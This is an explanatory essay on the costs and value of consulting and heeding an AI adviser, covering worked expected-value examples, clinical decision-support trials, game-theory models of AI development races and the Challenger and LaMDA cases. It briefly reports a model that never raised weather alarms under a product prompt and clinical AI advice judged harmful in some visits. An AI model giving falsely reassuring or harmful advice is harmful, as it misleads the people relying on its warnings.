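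Heeding the adviser costs far more than asking it, but is still well worth the money. At $1 million a day, the delays cost an average of $5.1 million per launch, while asking costs $0.1 million. In return, the company avoids eight disasters in every 100 launches, each of which would have left it $250 million worse off than a safe launch. That saves an average of $20 million per launch, for a net gain of $14.8 million.

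On these numbers, a designer should make the adviser more accurate before making it faster. Instant answers would add only $0.1 million to the value of consulting it. Halving the false-alarm rate would add $1.35 million, and catching 90 per cent of harmful launches instead of 80 would add $2.2 million.

The result doesn't depend on each figure being exact. The next table shows how far each would have to change, with the others held fixed, before consulting stopped being worthwhile.

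| Input | In the example | Value at which V is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 10% | 1.7% |
| Share of harmful launches objected to, h | 80% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate, f | 10% | 65% |
| Share of objections heeded, r | 100% | 0.7% |
| Gain from a safe launch, G | 50 | 214 |
| Own loss from a harmful launch, L | 200 | 15 |
| Value of the fallback, b | 20 | −67 |
| Consultation time, t | 2.5 hours | 14.9 days |

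### How many false alarms can she afford?

Heeding a false alarm costs the chief executive $30 million. Nine of the adviser's 17 objections are false alarms, yet she does better to heed them all, because a correct objection is worth much more to her than a false alarm costs. She would only break even if the adviser objected to about 65 per cent of safe launches, at which point about seven in every eight of its objections would be false.

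She can also decide on each objection separately. Heeding an objection is worthwhile if the chance that it is correct exceeds the cost of waiting divided by the loss that waiting prevents. In the example, that threshold is 30 ÷ 250, or 12 per cent, and the chance that the objection is correct is 8 in 17, or 47 per cent.

Real systems fall on both sides of that line. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes AI models that check an educational AI product for failures. At first, only 24 of their 4,002 flags (0.6 per cent) were correct. After the developers calibrated the models, 43 of 88 flags (49 per cent) were correct. Given her payoffs, the chief executive should ignore flags from the uncalibrated system and heed those from the calibrated one. The calibrated models also caught all 570 artificial examples of blatant failure, so they didn't gain precision by missing obvious problems, though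 they may still have missed subtle ones.

Even the wording of an adviser's instructions can greatly change its false-alarm rate. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, gave a Claude model the same official weather data under two prompts. In 32 cases with no official alert, the model never raised an alarm under the prompt written for the finished product, but did so in 87.5 per cent of cases under a neutral prompt. If the chief executive heeded every objection, an adviser with the first rate would be worth 17.5 to her, and one with the second would be worth −6.1. The study was small, covered one model and counted even a "minor" warning as an alarm, so the true range for business advice may be narrower.

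A chief executive who knew that her adviser objected to nearly every safe launch would stop heeding its objections. She would then lose only the $0.1 million of consultation time and whatever the correct warnings would have saved her.

The 12 per cent line also applies to the chance of harm before the adviser answers. At 10 per cent, launching without advice is better than waiting. At 20 per cent, a chief executive without an adviser should wait the 30 days, because launching at once would earn her nothing on average. An adviser would help her mainly when it did not object. With the same accuracy as before, it would clear 76 per cent of launches, so consulting it would bring her average launch forward by almost 23 days, which is worth about $12.7 million.

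### When other people bear the harm

Now suppose a harmful launch hurts only outsiders. The company still makes $50 million from it, so its loss L, in millions of dollars, is −50. Heeding a correct objection now costs the chief executive $30 million, the same as heeding a false alarm.

V = 0.08 × (−50 + 20) − 0.09 × (50 − 20) − 0.1 = −2.4 − 2.7 − 0.1 = −5.2

Nearly all of this is the cost of heeding its objections. The adviser's accuracy and the time it takes to consult have not changed, but consulting it now produces a loss of 5.2 instead of a gain of 14.8.

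Suppose the $250 million loss from each disaster falls on outsiders instead of the company. The adviser then saves them an average of $20 million per launch. If the delay costs the outsiders nothing, consulting still has a combined net benefit of $14.8 million, but the chief executive pays $5.2 million for a benefit that goes to other people. She may do so because she cares about them. If she cares only about profit, she will override the objection or stop consulting the adviser.

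Liability can change her incentive. If a court made the company pay part of the outsiders' loss, she would break even once its share reached about 26 per cent. The improvement would come from moving the cost of the harm back to the decision-maker, without changing the adviser.

A correct warning about the principal's own losses benefits her, even if it takes 30 days to act on. Heeding a warning leaves her worse off when the warning is false, when others would bear the harm, or when rivalry changes the payoffs.

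### When a rival changes the payoffs

In the example, waiting 30 days costs the chief executive 30 days of profit and nothing else. If a rival uses the month to sign up her customers, the fallback is worth less. Suppose that waiting leaves her with a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 20. A false alarm now costs 100 instead of 30, and a correct objection saves her 150 instead of 220. The value of consulting falls to

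0.08 × 150 − 0.09 × 100 − 0.1 = 2.9.

She still gains slightly by heeding the adviser. Launching without asking would be better only if the fallback lost her more than about $67 million. Strong competition therefore doesn't automatically make heeding the adviser a mistake, because causing a disaster would also put her behind.

Competition can also reduce the benefit of a correct warning. If a rival would cause the same disaster while she waits, and the damage would fall on her too, heeding the warning doesn't save her the $200 million. The formula above assumes that her own restraint prevents the harm, so in that case it overstates the value of consulting.

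### When the answer comes too late

Suppose a large customer will choose a supplier in two hours and the launch is worth nothing afterwards. The thorough review would finish half an hour after the deadline. By waiting for it, the chief executive gives up the $25 million she could have expected from launching without advice. The value of consulting drops from $14.8 million to −$25 million, and this time the entire loss comes from the time spent consulting.

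A quick check of under four minutes would still fit. Launching in 30 days is no longer a useful fallback, so b = 0, and a quick check as accurate as the full review would be worth

0.08 × 200 − 0.09 × 50 = 11.5,

less about $3,000 for the time. Even if it caught only half as many harmful launches, it would be worth about 3.5. A less thorough answer before the deadline is much better than a thorough one after it.

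A longer window affects heeding more than asking. If the customer decides in ten days, the 2.5-hour review fits easily, but heeding an objection that calls for a 30-day wait amounts to not launching. The value of consulting is then about 11.4. Most business deadlines probably leave hours to spare but not a month.

It is easy to misjudge afterwards whether asking was worth the time. *Gather or Act?* (2026) studies whether people and systems responding to incidents in computer-controlled machinery should collect more evidence or act at once. It scores each choice by averaging over the causes that still looked possible at the time, instead of using only the true cause. This changed the answer on whether to gather or act in 15 per cent of ambiguous decisions in ordinary conditions and 22 per cent in a stress test. A decision rule trained on these scores also had 11 per cent less regret (loss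 compared with the best available choice) in the stress test. By the same reasoning, a chief executive whose launch turns out to be safe shouldn't conclude that she wasted the 2.5 hours.

### Both costs in a clinic

Some measurements of people using an AI adviser on real decisions come from medicine. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a program called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit. If it finds a serious problem, it shows a red alert, which the clinician must acknowledge but may override.

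Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians who worked either with or without an AI program that advised them. Doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the program, and found 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among those who had used it. The program answered in under three seconds on average, but the median time a clinician spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

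The wait for answers can't explain most of that difference. The program gave about 7.5 answers per visit, so waiting for all of them would have taken less than 25 seconds. Visits with few answers took about the same time in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of answers rose. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians spent the extra time responding to the advice. Some of this was consultation time, such as reading an alert, and some was time spent heeding the advice, such as examining the patient again. The study doesn't separate the two. OpenAI, whose model the program used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

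A later randomised trial of the program found no such slowdown. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a median time of 11 minutes both with and without it. Treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients in each group, with no significant difference between the groups, so even a good adviser would have had few failures to prevent.

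### Which inputs are hardest to know?

The chief executive can time a consultation, estimate a day's lost sales and count how many objections she heeds, though she may heed some only in part. Of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians followed 19.5 per cent fully, 57.3 per cent partly and 23.2 per cent not at all. If the chief executive heeded only a fifth of objections, consulting would be worth about 2.9 instead of 14.8.

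The formula also uses a single r for correct and false objections, but people may not treat them alike. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier review of 1,469 visits, which found harmful advice in 115. Clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of these, or 58 per cent. Where the clinician's own first notes contained a risk, the AI's advice led to the risk being reduced or removed in only 18 per cent of visits. If the chief executive heeded 18 per cent of correct objections and 58 per cent of false ones, consulting would be worth about 1.5. This is only a rough guide, because harmful medical advice is not quite the same as a false alarm, but it shows that a principal can lose most of an adviser's value by heeding the wrong objections.

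Advice can also change what the principal finds out for herself. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who hears from an AI and then decides how much further investigation to pay for. They prove that the AI's advice never lowers the average quality of her final decision when the truth has only two possibilities, such as "harmful" and "safe", but that it can when there are three. In their example, a treatment helps a severely ill patient a lot and a mildly ill one slightly, but hurts a patient with a third condition. The advice may seem so decisive that the doctor skips a test worth doing. The formula above leaves out this danger because it has only two possibilities.

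The adviser's accuracy is harder to measure because if the chief executive heeds an objection and cancels a launch, nobody learns whether the launch would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses it in predicting recovery from neurological illness, where doctors' own forecasts can affect which patients' outcomes become known. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. A company could do the same with cancelled launches, but the experts might share the adviser's mistakes.

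A "not yet" objection gives the company more evidence about whether the adviser was right than a "never" does, because staff use the 30 days to test for the flaw it suspected. If the company records the results, it can estimate how many of the adviser's objections are correct. To find out what the adviser misses, it also has to follow up on the launches that went ahead.

The chance of harm and the size of the loss are probably the hardest inputs to estimate. A company may never have had that kind of disaster, and its past launches are mostly ones that somebody considered safe. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that when people see outcomes for only some decisions, the data fit a range of possible risks of very large losses. More data of the same kind would not settle which is right, but the paper's method can identify which missing outcomes would be most useful to collect.

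With the other inputs as in the example, the chief executive only has to judge whether the chance of harm is above 1.7 per cent. If her staff's estimates run from 3 to 10 per cent, they don't need to agree on a figure, because the adviser is worth consulting anywhere in that range.

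## Why might a competitor ignore a warning it believes?

A chief executive may believe her adviser's warning and launch anyway, because she expects a rival to launch if she doesn't. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races. The competitors in these models know without an adviser that moving fast is dangerous, but they take the risk because the safer course is slower.

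### Paying for safety with speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

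Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance:

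s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

That point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

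| Teams | Enmity, e | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely here. But adding teams doesn't raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

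Knowing more about rivals can also add danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind may cut safety to stay in front. An adviser that told the chief executive how near her competitors were could therefore lead her to take more risk. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that the danger depends on how decisive a small lead is. If luck also plays a large part in who wins, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because teams that find they are far apart compete less hard.

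In this model, consulting an adviser does not lower the chief executive's score, even if she learns that her tests missed a type of misuse. Her score falls only if she raises s, for example by waiting 30 days to run the missing tests.

### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same trade-off as a budget. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

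The expected value to a firm of reaching AGI also depends on the number of firms. It is positive below a critical number and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe is worth −100. At a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 20 on average. If extra competitors push the risk to 60 per cent, it is worth −20.

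A firm that believes a warning of catastrophe may still keep competing. In an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation, yet still spend billions on developing it. A rule that binds every firm lets each of them slow down without losing its place.

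Extra money or computing power speeds up the arrival of AGI however many firms are competing. It can also reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they have enough for both safety and speed, but it increases that risk once the number of firms passes a critical point.

Paying an AI adviser and reading its answers would use almost none of a company's budget, but heeding its objection could use a great deal, because the company would have to move staff and computing power from building its next model to checking the current one.

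Adding competitors doesn't make every dangerous race worse. In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, studied a race in which everyone loses if the players' unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. He found that going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but additional players reduce recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will heed a warning, unless one also knows how the danger arises.

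### When a rival would cause the same harm

Dziuda's explanation assumes that a disaster harms the chief executive whoever causes it. Suppose the disaster would cost her $200 million, and a rival will cause it with probability q if she holds back. Holding back then saves her, on average, only 1 − q of the loss, or $20 million if q = 0.9.

We can add this to the launch example, where a harmful launch leaves her with −200 and waiting 30 days leaves her with 20. Eight of every 17 objections are correct, and heeding a false alarm costs her 30. If a rival's disaster would also leave her with −200, heeding a correct objection gains her (1 − q) × 220 instead of 220. The table shows her average gain from heeding an objection, in millions of dollars. In the last column, rivals also take customers while she waits, so waiting leaves her with −50.

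| Chance that a rival causes the same disaster anyway, q | She loses a month's profit | She also loses customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 18 |
| 25% | 62 | 0 |
| 50% | 36 | −18 |
| 90% | −6 | −46 |
| 100% | −16 | −53 |

If waiting costs her only a month's profit, she should heed the objection unless q is above about 85 per cent. If she also loses customers, that threshold drops to 25 per cent, even though she believes the warning equally throughout the table. Her restraint is less useful when the harm is shared, and competition makes it more expensive. Together, these effects can lead her to ignore a warning she would heed if only one of them applied.

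It is easy to overestimate q. Even if a rival is certain to launch within the month, its model may not have the same flaw. If there is an even chance that it does, and the flaw is certain to cause the disaster, q is 50 per cent. Some of the harm may also fall only on the company that launches the flawed model. A court will make only that company pay damages, so by holding back she avoids them whatever her rivals do.

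### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes shared harm to its limit. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a share 1 − S of its value while the follower gets S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

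leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds the *preemption threshold*,

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π],

which doesn't contain D at all. Deploying has a positive expected value only above the *survival threshold*,

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

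Between the two, players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

Suppose that I = 20, π = 0.8, D = 200 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. The preemption threshold is 25 and the survival threshold is 75. If the AGI is worth 50, the leader can expect −20 and the follower −40. Each would rather lead than follow, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed.

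If the loss from the catastrophe doubles to 400, the survival threshold rises to 125 and the preemption threshold stays at 25, so the region between them is twice as wide. The players deploy in the same circumstances as before, but more of those deployments now have a negative expected value. At V = 50, the leader expects −60 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 20.

This result holds only if q is 1, because the follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. If the rival might wait, or might build a safer system, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. The result also requires that most of the prize go to the winner. If the follower got 40 per cent of the value in the first example, both thresholds would be 125 and the region between them would disappear.

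Tan considers a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. This gives the player an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference in safety. If the chief executive puts her own chance of success at 80 per cent and her rival's at 70, it is worth 20 in the first example, and the preemption threshold drops from 25 to zero. This reason becomes stronger the worse she thinks a catastrophe would be.

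Suppose instead that the adviser finds a flaw in her own model, and the warning lowers her estimate of her chance of success to 60 per cent while the rival's stays at 70. By the same formula, her threshold rises to about 67. So a general warning that AGI is dangerous may leave her decision unchanged, or even hurry her, while a warning about a flaw in her own system gives her a reason to let the rival go first.

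Tan's players lose nothing by asking for advice. The delay that matters to them comes from safety research, which raises π, but a player who takes time for it may find that the other has already deployed.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

In these models, a company may ignore a warning because it wants to win the prize or because it disregards the part of the harm that falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two motives for three AI companies during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

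Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money later. A company deciding alone would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Ignoring the harm to its two rivals adds 0.5 points to the requirement, and the chance to win the prize from them adds 7.5.

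Suppose an adviser correctly says that a month's delay would cut the hazard by 5 points. Each of the three companies would reject the advice if it had to delay alone, but all three would welcome a rule that made them all delay.

| What drives the companies | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both the prize and disregard for rivals' losses | 18 months | 75% |
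| Only disregard for rivals' losses | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 69 months | 6% |

If the companies still compete for the prize but each counts all the harm from its own research, the probability is 33 per cent. Neither competing for the prize nor ignoring part of the harm produces the full race on its own, because a company that counts only a third of the harm will run three times as much risk for the same private gain.

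These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The prize would therefore have to contribute the 7.5 points to explain such a race, but nobody has measured its actual contribution.

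Unlike the other models, this one can be used to estimate the effect of time spent consulting. Each month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If three companies are level, a 30-day delay reduces one company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. A thorough two-and-a-half-hour review by an adviser reduces it by about 0.006 percentage points, even if all other work stops during it. Ten 30-day delays would reduce it to about 19 per cent if the rivals never waited.

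### Why a company that is behind takes more risk

When a prize depends on rank, a competitor that is behind can benefit from a gamble that makes its average result worse. Suppose a large customer will buy whichever model scores highest in a test. One company expects to score 90 and expects its rival to score 100. If the first company skips its safety checks and tries an unproven training method instead, it has an even chance of scoring 110 or 50. Its average falls to 80, but its chance of winning the contract rises from zero to one half. If the customer paid in proportion to the score, the gamble would reduce the company's expected revenue.

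The company in front has the opposite incentive. It wins with 100 if the other scores 90, so a gamble could only lose it the contract. The same pattern appears in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when two teams know only their own capability. At e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8 and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. An adviser should therefore expect a trailing company to override more objections than a leading one, even if both believe them equally.

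The rules of a race can also give a losing competitor little reason to be careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an experimental game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development earns 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other company does. It also adds to a company's risk of a setback, but only a company that finishes first or ties for first can suffer one. A company that is far behind can therefore take the extra points with little to lose, because its risk matters only if it catches up.

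### Is AI development that kind of race?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when this description is correct.

Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. Accelerating is then worth an extra

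(0.5 − x)(A − B)

to a country, before it counts the shared cost.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating is worth 16 to a country before counting the loss c. If the rival is accelerating too, c falls on both countries anyway, so joining in still gains the country 16. If the rival is holding back, accelerating causes a loss that both would otherwise have avoided. When c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 16, the race is a coordination game in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

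A larger c also reduces how much a country needs to trust its rival. At c = 40, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 16/40, or 40 per cent. At c = 160, the chance only has to be above 10 per cent. This is the shared harm case again, with 1 − q as the chance that the rival holds back.

A larger catastrophe makes restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes no difference in Tan's. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that haven't yet begun to race, whereas the suicide region applies once a country expects its rival to accelerate by default. The dispute is mainly over what each country can assume about the other.

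Fear of losing can lead a competitor to ignore a warning it believes when it doubts that its rival has really paused. If both sides have paused, neither is being beaten, so a competitor considering racing alone has only to weigh the chance of winning against the risk of disaster. Suppose winning is worth W to it, a disaster would do it harm D, and its project would cause one with probability p. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means that p must be below W/(W + D). If a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 20 per cent.

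### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a state's own interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They then reduce the value of both racing to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

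That change alone doesn't alter the best choice. Racing still beats holding back when the other side races (1 against 0) and when it doesn't (4 against 3). The argument works only if the value of racing alone falls below 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the prize could lower it that far. They question whether the winner would gain the *decisive strategic advantage* that supporters of racing expect, a lead big enough to dominate the world. A state may need to be many steps ahead for that, and a rival can close the gap by stealing the leader's model or training its own on the leader's outputs. A rival that expected to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

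Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will. They consider such certainty implausible and point out that a state's conduct affects its opponent's. Their doubts about the prize also apply more to states seeking domination than to companies seeking customers, because a rival company can win a contract during the chief executive's 30-day delay without dominating the world.

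One argument about safety research also applies to AI advisers. Much of that research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, and there is little point in finding out if nobody is able to stop. There is equally little point in consulting an adviser whose objections the company is never in a position to heed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms concerned only with profit may hold back without any agreement. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold.

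If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does. At intermediate risk, both pacing and racing are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this range, two evenly matched firms get 0.40 each if they pace together and about 0.34 each if they race. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout.

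Restraint works better here than in Tan's model because the leading firm sets the level of risk and can reduce it by pausing, and the other firm sees the pause and can respond. If firms hide their newest models until release, cheating goes unnoticed for longer and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse in a model where teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. A company that learns about a rival may cut safety out of fear, or it may be reassured that the rival has slowed down too.

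### The assumptions that decide it

| Assumption | A believed warning is easier to ignore if | It is easier to heed if |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A rival would cause the same harm anyway | The harm depends on her own action |
| Prize | Nearly all of it goes to whoever is first | Those who arrive later still earn a good share |
| Value of a small lead | A month's lead settles the contest | Luck, copying or customers who switch can undo it |
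| Rivals' response | They can't see her restraint or won't return it | They can see it and slow down too |
| Her own loss | It is small compared with the gain from speed | It is large compared with that gain |

The amount of harm a company can prevent by heeding its AI adviser can vary from one warning to the next. If the adviser finds that the company's safety filter fails in one language, rivals' models may well not have the same fault, and a fix might take days. The company can prevent nearly all of that harm itself. If the adviser warns that any model above a certain capability could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and two rivals are about to release such models, the company may prevent very little harm by holding back its own.

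Competitions also differ in how much the winner takes. A company bidding for a single ten-year contract is in something close to a winner-takes-all race, while one that sells monthly subscriptions can win back customers it loses. Even in Gan's scenario, where rivalry is strong enough to produce a dangerous race, a company one year ahead of two competitors that are level with each other has only a 55 per cent chance of winning.

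## What did warnings cost the organisations that followed or rejected them?

The race models assume that organisations lose something by holding back. Four real decisions, one about a space shuttle and three about AI products, give some idea of what organisations have lost by heeding or overriding a warning.

All of these warnings came from people, not AI systems. That makes little difference to the cost of heeding them, but the cases can't show whether leaders would listen to an AI.

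| Decision | Who warned | Consultation time | Cost of heeding | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching Challenger, January 1986 | Engineers at the booster manufacturer | 5.5 hours, during the countdown | Probably a few days | Launched |
| Releasing Google's LaMDA chatbot, before late 2022 | Google's own executives | Unclear | The chance to be first | Held back |
| Releasing Bing Chat, February 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft's partner | Unclear | Time for more training | Released |
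| Releasing Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's own staff | 24 hours for the first review | Nine weeks without a public version | Released to a few partners |

### The Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, NASA postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger until 9:38 the next morning because of strong crosswinds. The forecast temperature for that time was 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape.

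The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 5:45 p.m. the engineers told NASA managers about their concern by telephone. On a second call, which lasted from 8:45 to about 11:15, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour, overruled their engineers and came back recommending the launch.

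The consultation took five and a half hours, and the launch was still ten hours away when it ended. The countdown continued throughout, so the consultation didn't delay the launch.

Heeding the warning would have meant waiting for warmer weather. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that a 53-degree limit might rule out a launch until April, about nine weeks away. He was considering the effect of a new rule on every flight, but Challenger needed only one warm enough day. Two days earlier, the managers had seen a forecast in the mid-sixties, so the wait would probably have been a few days.

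NASA had accepted a day's delay for wind only hours earlier. Crosswinds were a familiar reason for delay, but no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy objected to creating one the night before a launch.

A longer discussion might not have changed the result, because the participants had reversed the burden of proof. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, testified that his team was used to proving it was ready to fly. That evening the team tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. Someone on the call pointed out that hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant.

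That comparison left out the flights without damage. All four earlier launches with O-rings at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. An AI adviser with the flight records could have made this count in minutes, giving the engineers the numbers NASA was asking for.

The people with final authority never heard the warning. At 11:30 p.m. Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

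Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The next shuttle flew 32 months later, a delay about 15 times as long as the nine weeks Mulloy feared and hundreds of times as long as a wait of two or three days.

The accident also helped a competitor, Europe's Ariane rocket, though not at once. In Satellite Today's *Columbia's Satellite Impact Limited* (2003), the analyst Marshall Kaplan says that the accident was a big reason for Ariane's success and that the United States never made up the lost ground. In 1986, some shuttle customers, including the British government, asked Arianespace to carry their satellites, but Ariane then had a failure of its own, as The Christian Science Monitor's *West faces costly gap in satellite launch schedule* reported. The newspaper's *NASA's hiatus no boon to overseas space launchers* added that Arianespace was booked through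 early 1989 and thought a rush of customers unlikely.

American policy made the loss worse. Before the accident, the government had encouraged satellite owners to use the shuttle, and the Atlas and Delta rockets had stopped launching, so the country had no substitute ready. According to Australian Aviation, the Reagan administration stopped NASA from competing for commercial launches in mid-1986 to help private rocket companies grow.

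### Google and LaMDA

Google announced its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but had not released it generally when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Newsio (2022) reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar technology, but that errors would harm it more because people have to be able to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Gizmodo contrasted Google's position with that of small start-ups that had little to lose.

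The executives' argument fits the earlier formula for the value of consulting. Google stood to lose more than OpenAI from a harmful launch (a larger L), so it could be right for Google to heed a warning that OpenAI was right to override. Much of that loss would fall only on the company whose chatbot made the mistakes, so Google could still avoid that part by holding back after a rival launched. Google may also have had another motive for caution, because it earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot could undercut.

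The fear soon proved justified. In February 2023 Google hurriedly announced a chatbot called Bard, whose first advertisement contained a factual mistake about a space telescope. The market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

Google's technology did not stay behind for long. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it compared the model with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Google was still a leading competitor. But people who got used to ChatGPT in 2022 had little reason to switch to a chatbot that was only as good. Google could recover from a late start because it had money, researchers and a search engine through which to offer a new product, whereas a small company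 that lets a rival go first may not be able to catch up.

### Microsoft and Bing Chat

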